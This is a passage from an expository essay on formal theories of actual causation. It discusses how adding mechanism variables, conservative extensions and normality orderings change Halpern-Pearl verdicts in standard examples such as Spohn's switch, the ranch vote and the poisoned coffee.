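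Yet he also insists that D is not just shorthand for "A is on and the switch is at 0". If it were, nobody could set D to 0 while A is on and the switch is at 0, just as nobody could make a man a bachelor while he stays married. The argument that A is not a cause depends on that setting. A modeller who includes a variable must therefore accept that it is possible to intervene on it, a point Halpern credits to Hitchcock. In the circuit, the intervention might correspond to a faulty connection on the left side of the switch.

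These two claims are in tension. If the left connection can fail, D corresponds fairly clearly to whether current flows through that connection, which an ammeter could measure. The ranch variables also have a plausible interpretation, since whoever counts the votes could overlook rule 1 even though a₁ and a₂ agree. TWO(−1) is harder to interpret. If the lamp has a separate detector for each position, which responds when two switches are in that position, one of the detectors could break. But if a chip looks up each combination of positions in a table, the lamp has no such part, and the required intervention does not correspond to any particular failure.

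Halpern remarks that the equation for C is the same in both switch stories, so the difference between them becomes meaningful only at the level of interventions. This suggests a test for structuring variables. Two stories differ causally if different parts of the process could fail independently. If they differ only in the wording of the same rule, it is doubtful that they should lead to different causes.

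### Is the richer model a different system?

In *What caused what?*, Larissa Albantakis and colleagues accept added variables when the naive model omits part of the story, such as the fact that Suzy's rock hit first. They object to adding variables in the lamp case because, if the switches are wired directly to the lamp, a model with intermediate variables describes "a different physical system", and its verdict does not solve the original problem. They also argue that the ranch variables only build the desired result into the model.

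Albantakis and colleagues change the definition instead. They average over all the states of the other variables rather than looking for a single contingency under which A matters. Wherever A is, seven of the nine combinations of positions for B and C light the lamp, so A's position alone doesn't change the chance that the lamp is on. The same is true of B alone and of C alone. But if B and C are both at −1, the lamp is certain to be on. They therefore identify the positions of B and C together as the cause, without adding variables.

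It is less successful with the ranch. The supplement to *What caused what?* reports that the agreeing votes of a₁ and a₂ are the cause, which matches intuition. But the calculation in the main text leaves the cause undetermined between those two votes and a second set, a₁'s vote plus the three dissenting votes. The second set also guarantees a round-up, because rule 1 applies if a₂ votes in favour and rule 2 applies if a₂ votes against. Excluding the dissenting votes requires knowing that rule 1 decided the outcome.

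The objection is therefore strongest for the lamp, because Weslake specifies only when the lamp is on. Spohn specifies that one route is live and the other dead, and Glymour specifies the rules, so the naive model leaves out part of the story in their cases. By the standard that Albantakis and colleagues apply to Suzy's rock, adding variables for the missing details is justified.

In real circuits, the same table of values can belong to different systems. An engineer can build Spohn's switch with one gate for ¬S ∧ A and another for S ∧ B. Engineers sometimes add a third gate for A ∧ B so that the output does not flicker when the switch changes. The third gate never changes the final value of C, but it is on when A, B and S are all 1. In a model with a variable for each gate, A is then a cause under the 2005 definition. If we turn off the gate for S ∧ B, C stays on only because A keeps the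 third gate on. The models with two and three gates describe different systems, but the naive model fits both, so we cannot use it to determine whether A was a cause in either.

### Branches in a program

In software, the program's specification often determines the variables. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2019), in *Causality & Control Flow*, use a more systematic source of mechanism variables for this setting, the program's control flow. Control flow is the order in which a program executes its statements, including which branch it takes at each condition. They give each relevant point in the program a variable that records whether execution reached it, and they separate these variables from the ones that hold data.

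They also define causes differently. A set of events is a sufficient cause if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other data variables take, and no smaller set does. When testing this, they keep closed every branch the program did not take.

We can apply their definition to Spohn's switch by writing the two stories as programs, in which C starts at 0:

- Spohn's story: if S is 0, set C to A; otherwise, set C to B.
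- The alternative story: if B is 1, set C to A ∨ S; otherwise, set C to A ∧ ¬S.

Without the rule about branches, A and B together guarantee C = 1, because C copies one or the other. B and S together also guarantee it. In Spohn's program, the branch that uses A did not run, so the rule keeps it closed. If S changes to 0, neither branch runs and C stays at 0, so A and B are no longer sufficient, and B and S are the only sufficient cause. In the alternative program, the branch for B = 1 did run, and it sets C to 1 if either A or S is 1. A is therefore part of a sufficient cause, together with B.

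These results match Halpern's verdicts, but the program's text determines which branches exist, so the analyst doesn't have to invent them. Some choice remains, because a compiler may replace the branches with simple logical operations, and an analyst of the machine code would then find neither branch.

Künnemann and colleagues also differ from Halpern on interventions. Halpern wants to be able to ask what would happen if a connection failed, while they assume a program's conditional statements work correctly and do not allow a control-flow variable to be part of a cause. Their definition still holds such a variable at "not reached" when the altered data would have led the program to that point, so it does not entirely avoid interventions on mechanisms.

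Künnemann and colleagues use an example to argue that only control-flow variables should be available as contingencies. A couple have agreed to go to a concert but can't remember whether it is Bach or Stravinsky. Each checks the same calendar note, which names Bach, and they take the train together because they are both going to the same concert. If we hold one partner's choice fixed at Bach and change the note, the other goes to Stravinsky and they don't take the train together. The 2005 definition therefore counts the note's naming Bach as a cause of their taking the train, even though they would also have taken it if the note had named Stravinsky.

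They tested their definition on 34 published examples, including the lamp and the ranch, and reported satisfactory results for all of them. In the lamp example, the definition counts B and C together as a cause without any control-flow variables. For many of the other examples, they had to add control-flow variables themselves. They do not claim that their modelling principles are universal or that control flow makes sense wherever there are causes.

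Halpern concludes that a model should describe the mechanism, especially when there is more than one, but he is similarly cautious and calls this a heuristic, not a general recipe.

### Whose intuitions?

Most of the verdicts that the added variables are supposed to yield are the researchers' own judgments. Halpern introduces his judgment about the alternative switch with "it seems to me" and concedes that the story is perhaps less natural than Spohn's. If other people judged both stories alike, the argument that the naive model is inadequate would be much weaker.

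For the bottle case, *Cause and Burn* cites several psychology studies in which people tended to say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not.

Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann tested more directly whether judgments change when the events and the equation stay the same, in *Assessing Singular Causation* (2018). They told 200 people about a kingdom with two watchtowers, each of which sends a carrier pigeon to the palace when barbarians approach. Participants first watched how long thirteen pigeons from each tower took to arrive. They then read that both towers had sent a pigeon at the same moment and that the palace had been alarmed, and rated how strongly they believed that a particular tower had caused the alarm.

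Both towers had sent a pigeon and either pigeon would have raised the alarm, so the naive model was the same for everyone. Only the flight times differed between the five groups of 40 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.91 when the tower's pigeons were much faster than the other tower's, 0.54 when the two were equally fast, and 0.11 when they were much slower. Four further experiments in Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2020), *Time and Singular Causation*, indicated that people combine this timing information with the strength of each cause.

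People therefore do not judge causes from the naive model alone. But the flight times were evidence about which pigeon had arrived first, so the experiment is more like the story of Suzy and Billy than Spohn's switch. In the switch example, all the facts are known and the stories differ only in how the device works. To test the two-story method directly, researchers would give two groups the same table of values, describe a different mechanism to each group, and ask whether A was a cause.

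Information about mechanisms also affects judgments of general causal claims. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) reports five experiments in which 1,730 people considered unlikely connections, such as one between raising twins and detecting tsunamis early. In one experiment, a full description of the mechanism raised ratings of the causal claim (coefficient 0.37), but raised ratings of the corresponding explanation more (0.70). The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). If something similar holds for particular events, the reluctance to call A a cause in Spohn's story may come partly from judging that A does not help explain why C came on.

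Experiments may also bear on whether to name causes separately or together. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, participants generally attributed an effect to the joint influence of the factors, whether or not they had information about the mechanism. This fits somewhat better with a definition that names B and C together as the cause of the lamp being on than with the 2005 definition, which lists them as two separate causes.

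## 2014 to 2016: how often added variables can flip a verdict

Adding variables for the two hits changes Billy's throw from a cause to a non-cause, and a richer model might change it back. Halpern and Hitchcock imagined an endless sequence of models, each with one more variable than the last, and asked whether the verdict on an event could keep alternating. If it could, a lawyer could reasonably object to a case that rested on any one of these models. If the verdict stayed the same from some model onward, that would be a strong reason to accept that model as detailed enough.

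In the same paper as the switch, lamp and ranch examples, Halpern showed that adding variables can flip a verdict back and forth forever. This cannot happen for a single event if the new variables behave normally, in a sense defined below. Philosophers had already found related problems in a theory of general causes.

### Strevens and Eberhardt on general causes

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causes by the effects of interventions. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y when the variables off the chain are held fixed.

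Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that both definitions make causation depend on the perspective of whoever chose the set. Woodward replied that X is a cause outright if it is a contributing cause relative to at least one set of variables. *Interventionism Defended* (McCain 2015) explains that this reply works only if adding variables to a set never removes a cause from it.

Strevens argued in 2008 that adding a variable to a causal model sometimes changes what counts as a cause. Suppose a careless experimenter wants to know whether bottled water causes heart disease, and gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food. The salt hardens their arteries, so the people who drink more water also have more heart disease. According to Strevens, if the only variables are salt, water and heart disease, feeding people salt counts as a proper intervention on water, and water counts as a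 cause. Once we add a variable for hardened arteries, the model includes a route from salt to heart disease that doesn't go through water. Feeding people salt then no longer counts as a proper intervention on water, so water no longer counts as a cause.

McCain replies that the salt was never a proper intervention, even relative to the three variables. If an experimenter gave people a fixed amount of water and varied only the salt, heart disease would still vary. In a more complex version, salty food leads people to drink either bottled water or red wine, and the wine offsets the harm from the salt. McCain answers that the experimenter could make people drink so much water that they would not drink the wine.

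These replies deal with the examples, but McCain also concludes that no argument of this kind can succeed. One of McCain's reasons is that a variable that is not a direct cause of another relative to a small set of variables will not become one when more are added. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt describes cases in which it does become one.

In the simplest of these, r depends on s and w. The probability that r = 1 is 0.2 if s and w have the same value and 0.8 if they differ, and w is 1 half the time. An experimenter who doesn't know about w will find that r is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, whatever the value of s. So s is not a cause of r in a model that contains only s and r. If we add w and hold it fixed, changing s moves the probability that r = 1 between 0.2 and 0.8.

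That case requires w to be 1 exactly half the time. Eberhardt's main example instead depends on how several probabilities are related, and none of them needs a special value. Here x affects z both directly and through y, and two unobserved variables, u and v, also affect z. With y and u held at 1, changing x from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that z = 1 from 0.8 to 0.65 if v = 1, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 if v = 0. Since v is 1 with probability 0.4, the average probability after the change is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8, the same as before, so the direct effect disappears.

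No experiment that sets any combination of x, y and z can reveal this effect. Eberhardt imagines one research group that studies x, y and z and another that studies u, x and z. Only the second finds that x directly affects z, although both groups' findings are correct for the variables they study.

Halpern cites Strevens and Eberhardt for the claim that adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause. In Eberhardt's main example, however, adding variables turns a non-cause into a cause. This example removes one of McCain's reasons for denying that a cause can become a non-cause, but it does not prove that Strevens was right that it can.

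### Adding detail without changing the old model

Whether a richer model changes the actual causes is a trivial question if the modeller may add anything. Halpern illustrates this by adding a new path to the richer bottle model. Let BH₁ be a new variable that is 1 whenever Billy throws, and let the bottle also shatter whenever BH₁ is 1. Billy's throw is now a cause, but only because we have given it a new way to break the bottle.

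Halpern excludes such changes by requiring the larger model to be a conservative extension of the smaller one. The larger model must keep the same exogenous variables and all the old endogenous ones. Each old variable must also have the same value in both models, in every context and for every setting of the other old variables. Halpern compares this to examining a situation with a better magnifying glass, which may reveal hidden variables but must not change the results of experiments on the old ones.

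The richer bottle model is a conservative extension of the naive one. In both models, the context alone determines who throws. Substituting the richer model's equations for the hits gives BS = ST ∨ (BT ∧ ¬ST), which equals the naive model's ST ∨ BT for all four combinations of ST and BT.

The model with the fresh path is not a conservative extension of the richer model. Suppose Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and we set both SH and BH to 0. In the richer model, the bottle survives because neither rock hits it. In the model with the fresh path, BH₁ is 1 and the bottle shatters.

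However, the model with the fresh path is a conservative extension of the naive model, since the bottle still shatters exactly when at least one child throws. The naive model has no variables for hits, so a second route for Billy's throw contradicts nothing in it. The requirement therefore preserves only what the original model already implies. Someone who starts from the naive model can conservatively add either the true account of what happened or a false one, and whether Billy's throw counts as a cause depends on which they add.

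Halpern proves that a conservative extension agrees with the old model on every statement that mentions only old variables, including statements about interventions on several of them at once. The proof orders the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones, then shows that the two models agree on each in turn.

It follows that adding variables conservatively can never change the result of the but-for test. Under the 2005 definition, a single event also remains a cause if we can show that it is one by holding other variables at their actual values. Other verdicts can change in two ways:

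- A cause can become a non-cause, as Billy's throw does, because we can reset the new variable to its actual value.
- A non-cause can become a cause because the new variable makes possible a contingency that the old model could not represent.

### Are new paths the explanation?

If Halpern and Hitchcock's conjecture about paths is right, a variable that only adds a step to an existing path should never change a verdict.

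The story in which Billy blocks Suzy's rock is a counterexample. Let T be 1 if Suzy throws, K be 1 if Billy blocks the rock, and I be 1 if the window stays intact. Billy blocks exactly when Suzy throws, so K = T, and the window stays intact if she doesn't throw or he blocks, so I = ¬T ∨ K. Two paths lead from her throw to the window, one direct and one through the block. Her throw is not a cause of the window staying intact, because without it the window would be safe whatever Billy did.

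Now add a variable F for the rock flying toward the window, with F = T and I = ¬F ∨ K. This is a conservative extension that still has two paths, and the direct path has only gained a step. But if we hold F at 1 and remove the throw, I = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so Suzy's throw becomes a cause under the 2005 definition.

The conjecture still fits the bottle story, but we can't conclude that a new variable is harmless just because it lies on an existing path. Its effect on the verdict depends on whether it allows a new contingency or a new way to reset the model.

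### One new variable for each witness

Halpern uses conservative extensions to show that the 2005 change to the definition was, in principle, unnecessary. He proves that if an event is a cause under the 2001 definition but not under the 2005 one, we can always extend the model conservatively so that the event is not a cause under the 2001 definition either.

The proof removes one witness at a time. A witness consists of a contingency and an alternative value for the candidate cause. The contingency must set at least one variable to a value it did not actually have, since otherwise the event would also be a cause under the 2005 definition.

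For each witness, Halpern adds a variable N, which is 1 if the candidate event occurs and the contingency holds, and 0 otherwise. N is therefore actually 0. The equation for the outcome stays the same except in two situations, in both of which the variables outside the contingency have the values that the old equations give them:

- The event occurs and the contingency holds, but N is 0. The outcome then does not happen.
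- The candidate has its alternative value and the contingency holds, but N is 1. The outcome then happens.

Each situation requires N to have a value other than the one its equation gives, which can happen only if someone intervenes on N. The old variables therefore behave as before, which makes the extension conservative.

In the loaded-gun case, the witness for counting A's loading as a cause of the prisoner's death (D = 1) is the contingency in which B shoots (B = 1) and C does not (C = 0).

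| Situation | A | B | C | N | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not load | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A loads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A loads, with N set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A does not load, with N set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The loading counted as a cause because of the first two rows. Now, if N is outside the contingency, we can reset it to its actual value of 0, and the third row shows that the prisoner lives even though A loads the gun. Including N in the contingency doesn't make the loading a cause either. If the contingency sets N to 0, the third row applies again. If it sets N to 1, the last row shows that the prisoner dies even if A doesn't load the gun.

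Halpern also shows that N creates no new witnesses for the same event. A model with finitely many variables and values has finitely many witnesses, so repeating the step eventually removes them all.

In the worst case, the theorem requires the modeller to add a variable for every contingency that appears in a witness. Halpern notes that the standard examples have only one or two witnesses, but he could not prove a useful upper limit. The number of possible contingencies grows quickly with the number of variables. If there are ten other variables with two values each, we can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

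The new variables can also be unnatural. In the loaded gun case, N is almost the same as E, the variable for B firing the gun that A loaded. They differ only when A loads and both B and C shoot. E is then 1, because B does fire the gun that A loaded, but N is 0. Halpern finds this strange, although N removes the unwanted cause as well as E does.

The same construction can also remove a cause we want to keep. In the disjunctive forest fire, the lightning is a cause only because of the contingency in which nobody drops a match. Suppose we add a variable N, which is 1 if lightning strikes and nobody drops a match, and change the equation for the fire in the same two ways as before. The lightning is then no longer a cause, although in the story it set the forest alight. This extension is also conservative, so a modeller who wants to use the theorem needs some other reason to believe that N represents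 part of the process.

### A verdict that never settles

To make a verdict alternate, Halpern starts with a model M₀ with two variables, A and B. Both are 1 in the actual context, but neither depends on the other, so A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1.

M₁ adds a variable X₁, which the context sets to 1. In this context, B is 0 only if A and X₁ are both 0. Unless we intervene on X₁, B is still 1 whatever the value of A, so the extension is conservative. But A is now a cause under the contingency X₁ = 0, because B then has the same value as A. With A at 1, B also stays at 1 when X₁ returns to 1, as AC2(b) requires.

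M₂ adds a variable Y₁ with the equation Y₁ = X₁. Now B is 0 in two cases: if A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, or if A is 1 and X₁ differs from Y₁. This extension is also conservative, because X₁ and Y₁ differ only if we intervene on Y₁.

| Situation in M₂ | A | X₁ | Y₁ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and X₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only X₁ set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
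| X₁ set to 0, Y₁ reset to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Y₁ set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A is no longer a cause. For B to be 0 without A, both X₁ and Y₁ must be 0, so the contingency has to set X₁ to 0. If it leaves Y₁ free, we can reset Y₁ to its actual value of 1, and the fourth row shows that B is then 0 even with A. If the contingency also sets Y₁ to 0, AC2(b) lets us apply only the Y₁ setting, and the last row shows that B is again 0.

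M₃ adds X₂, which is also actually 1. B is now 0 if A and X₂ are both 0, as well as in the cases where it was already 0 in M₂. A is again a cause of B, under the contingency X₂ = 0. M₄ adds Y₂ = X₂, which cancels the effect of X₂ as Y₁ cancelled that of X₁. The sequence can continue without end, and each model is a conservative extension of the one before. Such a sequence can start from any model with two events that both occur and do not depend on each other.

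The variables in this proof have no particular meaning, but we can build a similar sequence from the poisoned coffee. The first model has variables only for the antidote and the victim's survival. Nobody poisons the coffee, so the victim survives either way and the antidote is not a cause. Next we add an assassin who could have poisoned the coffee. Under the contingency that he does, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote is now a cause. When we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes his poison, the antidote stops being a cause. Adding a second assassin, with a different poison that the same antidote would neutralize, makes it a cause again until we add a variable for that neutralization too.

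The verdict in the coffee sequence alternates under both the 2001 and 2005 definitions. Halpern's own sequence needs the 2005 clause to alternate, because under the 2001 definition the contingency that sets both X₁ and Y₁ to 0 still makes A a cause in M₂.

Woodward's way of avoiding relativity would therefore work badly for actual causes. If an event were a cause whenever some conservative extension made it one, the antidote would count as a cause of the victim's survival merely because someone could have poisoned the coffee. Almost any precaution against a danger that never arose would likewise count as a cause of safety.

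McDonald's principle of Evident Mediation handles the coffee example better. It requires any model that includes an assassin to also include the neutralizing of his poison, which rules out every model in the sequence where the antidote counts as a cause. The antidote is not a cause in any of the remaining models, so the verdict stays the same as a modeller adds each assassin together with the corresponding neutralizing variable.

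### When a non-cause stays a non-cause

Halpern calls the alternation theorem "somewhat disconcerting" because looking more closely at a situation should not keep reversing our verdict on whether something is a cause when nothing we learn contradicts what we knew. His solution is to require that a witness world be at least as normal as the actual world, according to the normality ordering.

The solution needs two assumptions. First, adding variables must not change which interventions on the old variables lead to a world at least as normal as the actual one. Second, the normality ordering must respect the equations for the new variables, meaning that a world is not at least as normal as the actual one if a new variable has a value other than the one its equation gives in the actual context.

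Under these assumptions, no conservative extension can make a single event a cause if it was not one already. Suppose the event did become a cause in the larger model, and consider the contingency that shows this. If the contingency sets each new variable to the value its equation would have given it anyway, we can drop those settings without changing anything, and the rest of the contingency would already have shown the event to be a cause in the old model. If the contingency sets some new variable to a different value, the second assumption excludes the witness world.

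In M₁, for example, the equation for X₁ sets it to 1. The world where A and X₁ are both 0 is therefore less normal than the actual world or not comparable to it, so A does not become a cause. Repeated extensions can then change the verdict on a single event at most once, from cause to non-cause.

The result also rules out the unwanted verdict in the story of the blocked rock, that Suzy's throw caused the window to stay intact. To reach that verdict, we had to keep her rock in flight without a throw, which violates the equation F = T. If the ordering respects that equation, her throw is still not a cause.

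### The vote with two scanners

The result does not fully extend to causes made up of several events. In Halpern's counterexample, two optical scanners record a vote, V. Their readings, S₁ and S₂, both equal V. A further variable, D, equals S₁ ∧ S₂. The candidate wins if at least one of V, S₁ and D is 1, and all three are actually 1.

In this first model, the reading S₁ = 1 is a cause of the win by itself. Under the contingency that there is no vote, the candidate wins if the first scanner registers a vote and loses otherwise. AC3 requires a cause to contain no unnecessary parts, so the two readings together are not a cause.

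The second model adds P = S₁ ∧ ¬V, which is 1 if the first scanner registers a vote that nobody cast. P replaces S₁ in the equation for the win. The third model adds Q = D ∧ ¬V, which is 1 if the combined reading registers a vote that nobody cast. Q replaces D.

| Model | The candidate wins if | Is S₁ = 1 a cause alone? | Are S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 1 a cause together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | V ∨ S₁ ∨ D | yes | no |
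| Second | V ∨ P ∨ D | no | yes |
| Third | V ∨ P ∨ Q | no | no |

In the second model, P works like the variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle. If there is no vote, we can reset P to its actual value of 0, so the first scanner's reading is no longer enough for a win. But if both scanners register a vote, D is 1 and the candidate wins even with P at 0. Neither reading is a cause alone, so the two together now satisfy AC3. In the third model, we can reset both P and Q to 0, and the candidate loses despite the two readings.

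The verdict on the pair of readings thus goes from no to yes to no, even though every extension is conservative and the ordering respects the equations for P and Q. Halpern proves that the verdict on a combination of events cannot go from yes to no to yes, so it can't alternate forever either.

The exception is also less serious than it looks. By Halpern's theorem, a combination of events can become a cause only if some part of it was already a cause in the smaller model. Here the pair becomes a cause because the first reading is no longer one by itself. The new variables make the cause larger but do not bring in events from outside it.

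### How strong is the assumption?

The result depends mostly on the second assumption, that violations of the new equations are abnormal. Halpern calls this assumption "clearly quite a strong one". The normality ordering compares worlds by the values of their endogenous variables and usually ignores the context, so a world in which neither child throws a rock can count as normal even though the context makes both throw.

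Saying that the ordering respects the equation for a new variable therefore means that what the variable does in the actual context is normal. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable, because we tend not to mention variables that have their expected values. A variable for an assassin could have three values: present and poisoning the coffee, present but not poisoning it, or absent. Absent is clearly the normal value. If we leave an absent assassin out of the model and add him later, a world in which he turns up with poison is less normal than the actual one, so adding him can't make the antidote a cause.

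The assumption is less reasonable when the new variable represents a backup. In the earlier case, where Billy throws at the window only if Suzy doesn't, her throw is a cause if the model has a variable for his. But if the modeller leaves that variable out and treats his readiness to throw as part of the context, the window breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so her throw is not a cause.

Adding Billy's throw is therefore a conservative extension that turns a non-cause into a cause, and almost everyone would call the new verdict an improvement. The stability result would prevent this change. Because Billy's equation has him throw whenever Suzy does not, the result requires a world in which neither child throws to be less normal than, or not comparable to, one in which Suzy breaks a window. Few people would accept that ranking. A modeller who rejects it gets the right verdict on Suzy's throw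 but loses the guarantee that non-causes stay non-causes.

So the assumption helps with the blocked rock and the extra assassins but not with the waiting backup. We cannot tell from the equations alone which kind of variable we are adding. The modeller has to judge whether a violation of the new equation would be strange in the situation, and the verdict can depend on that judgment.

### Do newly noticed variables matter?

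Halpern also argues that alternation is no problem in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. This discovery should change the child's view of what caused what. But few further discoveries should matter, because most variables we have not yet noticed are almost certainly irrelevant except in highly abnormal circumstances. If they were relevant, Halpern suggests, we would probably have noticed them sooner.

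This is plausible for bottles, which people have broken for thousands of years, but less convincing for the cases in which people most need an answer. Accident investigators and software engineers usually ask about causes because something unfamiliar has gone wrong, and their aim is often to find a mechanism that nobody had considered.

The idea that relevant variables would already have attracted attention also faces a difficulty. By definition, a conservative extension leaves the result of every experiment on the old variables unchanged. We can test whether the bottle shatters when each child throws or doesn't, but we cannot learn from the results alone that the naive model lacks variables for the hits. Eberhardt's unobserved variables are similarly hidden from anyone who experiments only on x, y and z. To find such a variable, we have to look inside the process, or at least notice that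 similar cases turn out differently for no reason we can identify.

Experience provides some protection of that second kind. If people often poisoned coffee, we would see that coffee drinkers sometimes die and would look for the reason. If a variable has never taken an unusual value in any case we know of, that value is probably abnormal, as the stability result requires. But this argument depends on having seen many similar cases, so it helps little with a new machine or a single historical event.

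It also assumes that modellers come across new variables by chance. A lawyer, or a company whose product has failed, may look for a variable because it would change the verdict. The alternation theorem shows that requiring conservative extension would not stop them. The opposing side would have to argue that the variable represents nothing real, or that the contingency it introduces is too far-fetched to count.

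## 2015 to 2026: new definitions and what they still need from the model

When adding a variable to a causal model corrects a verdict about what caused what, adding another can often reverse it. A definition that gave the right answers in simple models would avoid this problem. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) proposed a definition that settles several of the disputed cases without added variables, and other researchers have since proposed more. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still calls a universal definition elusive and notes that some authors no longer look for one.

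No definition that uses only the equations and values can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's in the naive model. The newer definitions differ, however, in which other cases still need extra variables.

### Holding variables only at their actual values

The 2015 definition keeps AC1 and AC3 but simplifies AC2. X = x now satisfies AC2 if there is an alternative value x′ and a set W of other variables such that the outcome does not happen when we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values. In symbols, the condition is [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ, where w\* stands for the actual values of W. The definition no longer allows contingencies contrary to fact, so AC2(b) holds automatically and can be dropped. Halpern's reason is that when people explain why Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle, they point to what actually happened: her rock hit it and his did not.

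In the naive model, where BS = ST ∨ BT, neither throw passes the test alone, because the other throw stays at 1 and the bottle still shatters. If we remove both throws, the bottle survives, so the two together are a cause. Halpern calls each throw part of a cause.

With SH and BH in the model, holding BH at its actual value of 0 makes Suzy's throw a cause by itself. Billy's throw is not even part of a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits whatever he does.

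The next table applies the 2015 definition to the earlier examples, with and without their mechanism variables.

| Example | Event | Simple model | With mechanism variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Suzy's throw | part of a cause | cause |
| Bottle | Billy's throw | part of a cause | neither |
| Loaded gun | A loads the gun | neither | neither |
| Poisoned coffee | the antidote | part of a cause | neither |
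| Spohn's switch | A, the disconnected source | part of a cause | neither |
| Weslake's lamp | A, the odd switch | neither | neither |
| Ranch | a₂ votes for the round-up | part of a cause | cause |
| Ranch | a₃ votes against it | part of a cause | neither |

The loaded gun and the lamp no longer need added variables. In Spohn's switch, C stays on if we remove A alone or turn the switch alone but goes off if we do both, so A = 1 and S = 1 together are a cause. Once the model includes D and E, C goes off if we hold D at 0 and turn the switch. The switch is then a cause by itself, so AC3 removes A.

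Under the new definition, what counts as a cause also depends less on which values a variable can take. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2005 definition, B is a cause if the model includes an intermediate amount for A, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A can dump only 0 or 100. Under the 2015 definition, only A is a cause in both models.

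How much the definition improves on its predecessors depends on whether parts of causes count as causes. Halpern says that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts. Unless parts count, neither the lightning nor the match caused the forest fire when either would have been enough to start it. But if every part counts, the antidote and Spohn's disconnected source are causes again in the simple models.

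Mechanism variables can settle this, but not neutrally. An anonymous reviewer suggested adding three variables to the disjunctive forest fire model: one for lightning without a match, one for a match without lightning, and one for both. The forest burns if any of them is 1. If we hold the first two at 0 and remove the lightning, the third becomes 0 and there is no fire. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and so is the match.

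Halpern then adds only the variable for a match without lightning, M = ¬L ∧ ML, with F = L ∨ M. Now the lightning is a cause, and the match is not part of any cause. He considers this result desirable, because the model's structure indicates that we care only about whether the fire was due to lightning.

This defence gives the modeller a lot of power. Both models are conservative extensions of the original, and M has its correct value in the second. An arsonist's lawyer could use the second model without stating anything false about lightning, matches or fires. To object, the prosecutor would have to ask what it means to hold M at 0 when the match falls and no lightning strikes. In the bottle story, the corresponding setting means Billy's rock misses. Here it would mean that a lit match fails to burn a dry forest, and nothing in the story suggests such a failure.

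### The engineer and the switch

In a story from Hall, an engineer flips a railway switch, which sends an approaching train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive.

If the model has variables only for the flip and the arrival, the flip is not a cause, because the train arrives either way. Halpern compares three ways of adding detail:

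| Added variables | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| which track the train takes | not a cause | not a cause |
| whether each track is blocked | cause | part of a cause |
| whether the train runs on each track | cause | cause |

In the second row, the flip is part of a cause, together with the left track being clear, because the train would not arrive if the engineer left the switch alone and the left track were blocked. Halpern counts only whole causes here and says the problem disappears.

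The third row is harder to explain away. Lee and Bareinboim use an equivalent electrical example, in which a switch S sends current through one of two circuits and a light Y is on if either is active:

- C₁ = S
- C₂ = ¬S
- Y = C₁ ∨ C₂

In the actual case, S and C₁ are 1 and C₂ is 0. If we hold C₂ at 0 and turn the switch, C₁ becomes 0 and the light goes off. S is therefore a cause under the 2015 definition, although the light would be on with the switch in either position if C₂ were free to change.

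### Does normality separate the switch from Suzy?

Halpern replies that a world in which the switch points left but the train does not take the left track is less normal than the actual one. Normality therefore rules out the witness.

But the same reasoning could also rule out Suzy's throw as a cause. Under the 2015 definition, her throw counts as a cause only because of the world in which she does not throw, Billy does, his rock fails to hit the intact bottle, and the bottle survives. This world violates the equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, just as the other world violates the equation for the left-hand track. The assumption behind Halpern's stability theorem, that the ordering respects the equations of added variables, would exclude both worlds.

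In the story, Billy's aim is perfect, and Suzy's throw would seem just as much a cause if he were a machine that never missed. So it doesn't seem enough to answer that rocks miss more often than trains vanish from the track.

*Causality Without Causal Models* defends holding variables fixed with a different kind of example. Suppose a person's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the person is. To isolate the effect through salary, we change the gender and hold the perceived reliability at its actual value. This deliberately breaks the equation for perceived reliability, so breaking an equation cannot be enough to disqualify a witness. But by the same standard, we may also hold C₂ at 0, and the switch remains a cause.

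The 2005 definition does better here when combined with normality. With it, we can test Suzy's throw under the contingency that Billy does not throw, which breaks none of the equations for the hits. The switch has no such contingency, because the light is off only when both circuits are inactive, and one of the equations must then fail. Halpern's simpler definition does not allow the contingency that would have separated the two cases.

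Other researchers have used norms to tell switches from preemption. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) examines seven definitions by the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther. In one standard example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The three most recent definitions count the trainee's shot as a cause partly because the supervisor's intention is deviant, in the sense that it violates a moral norm.

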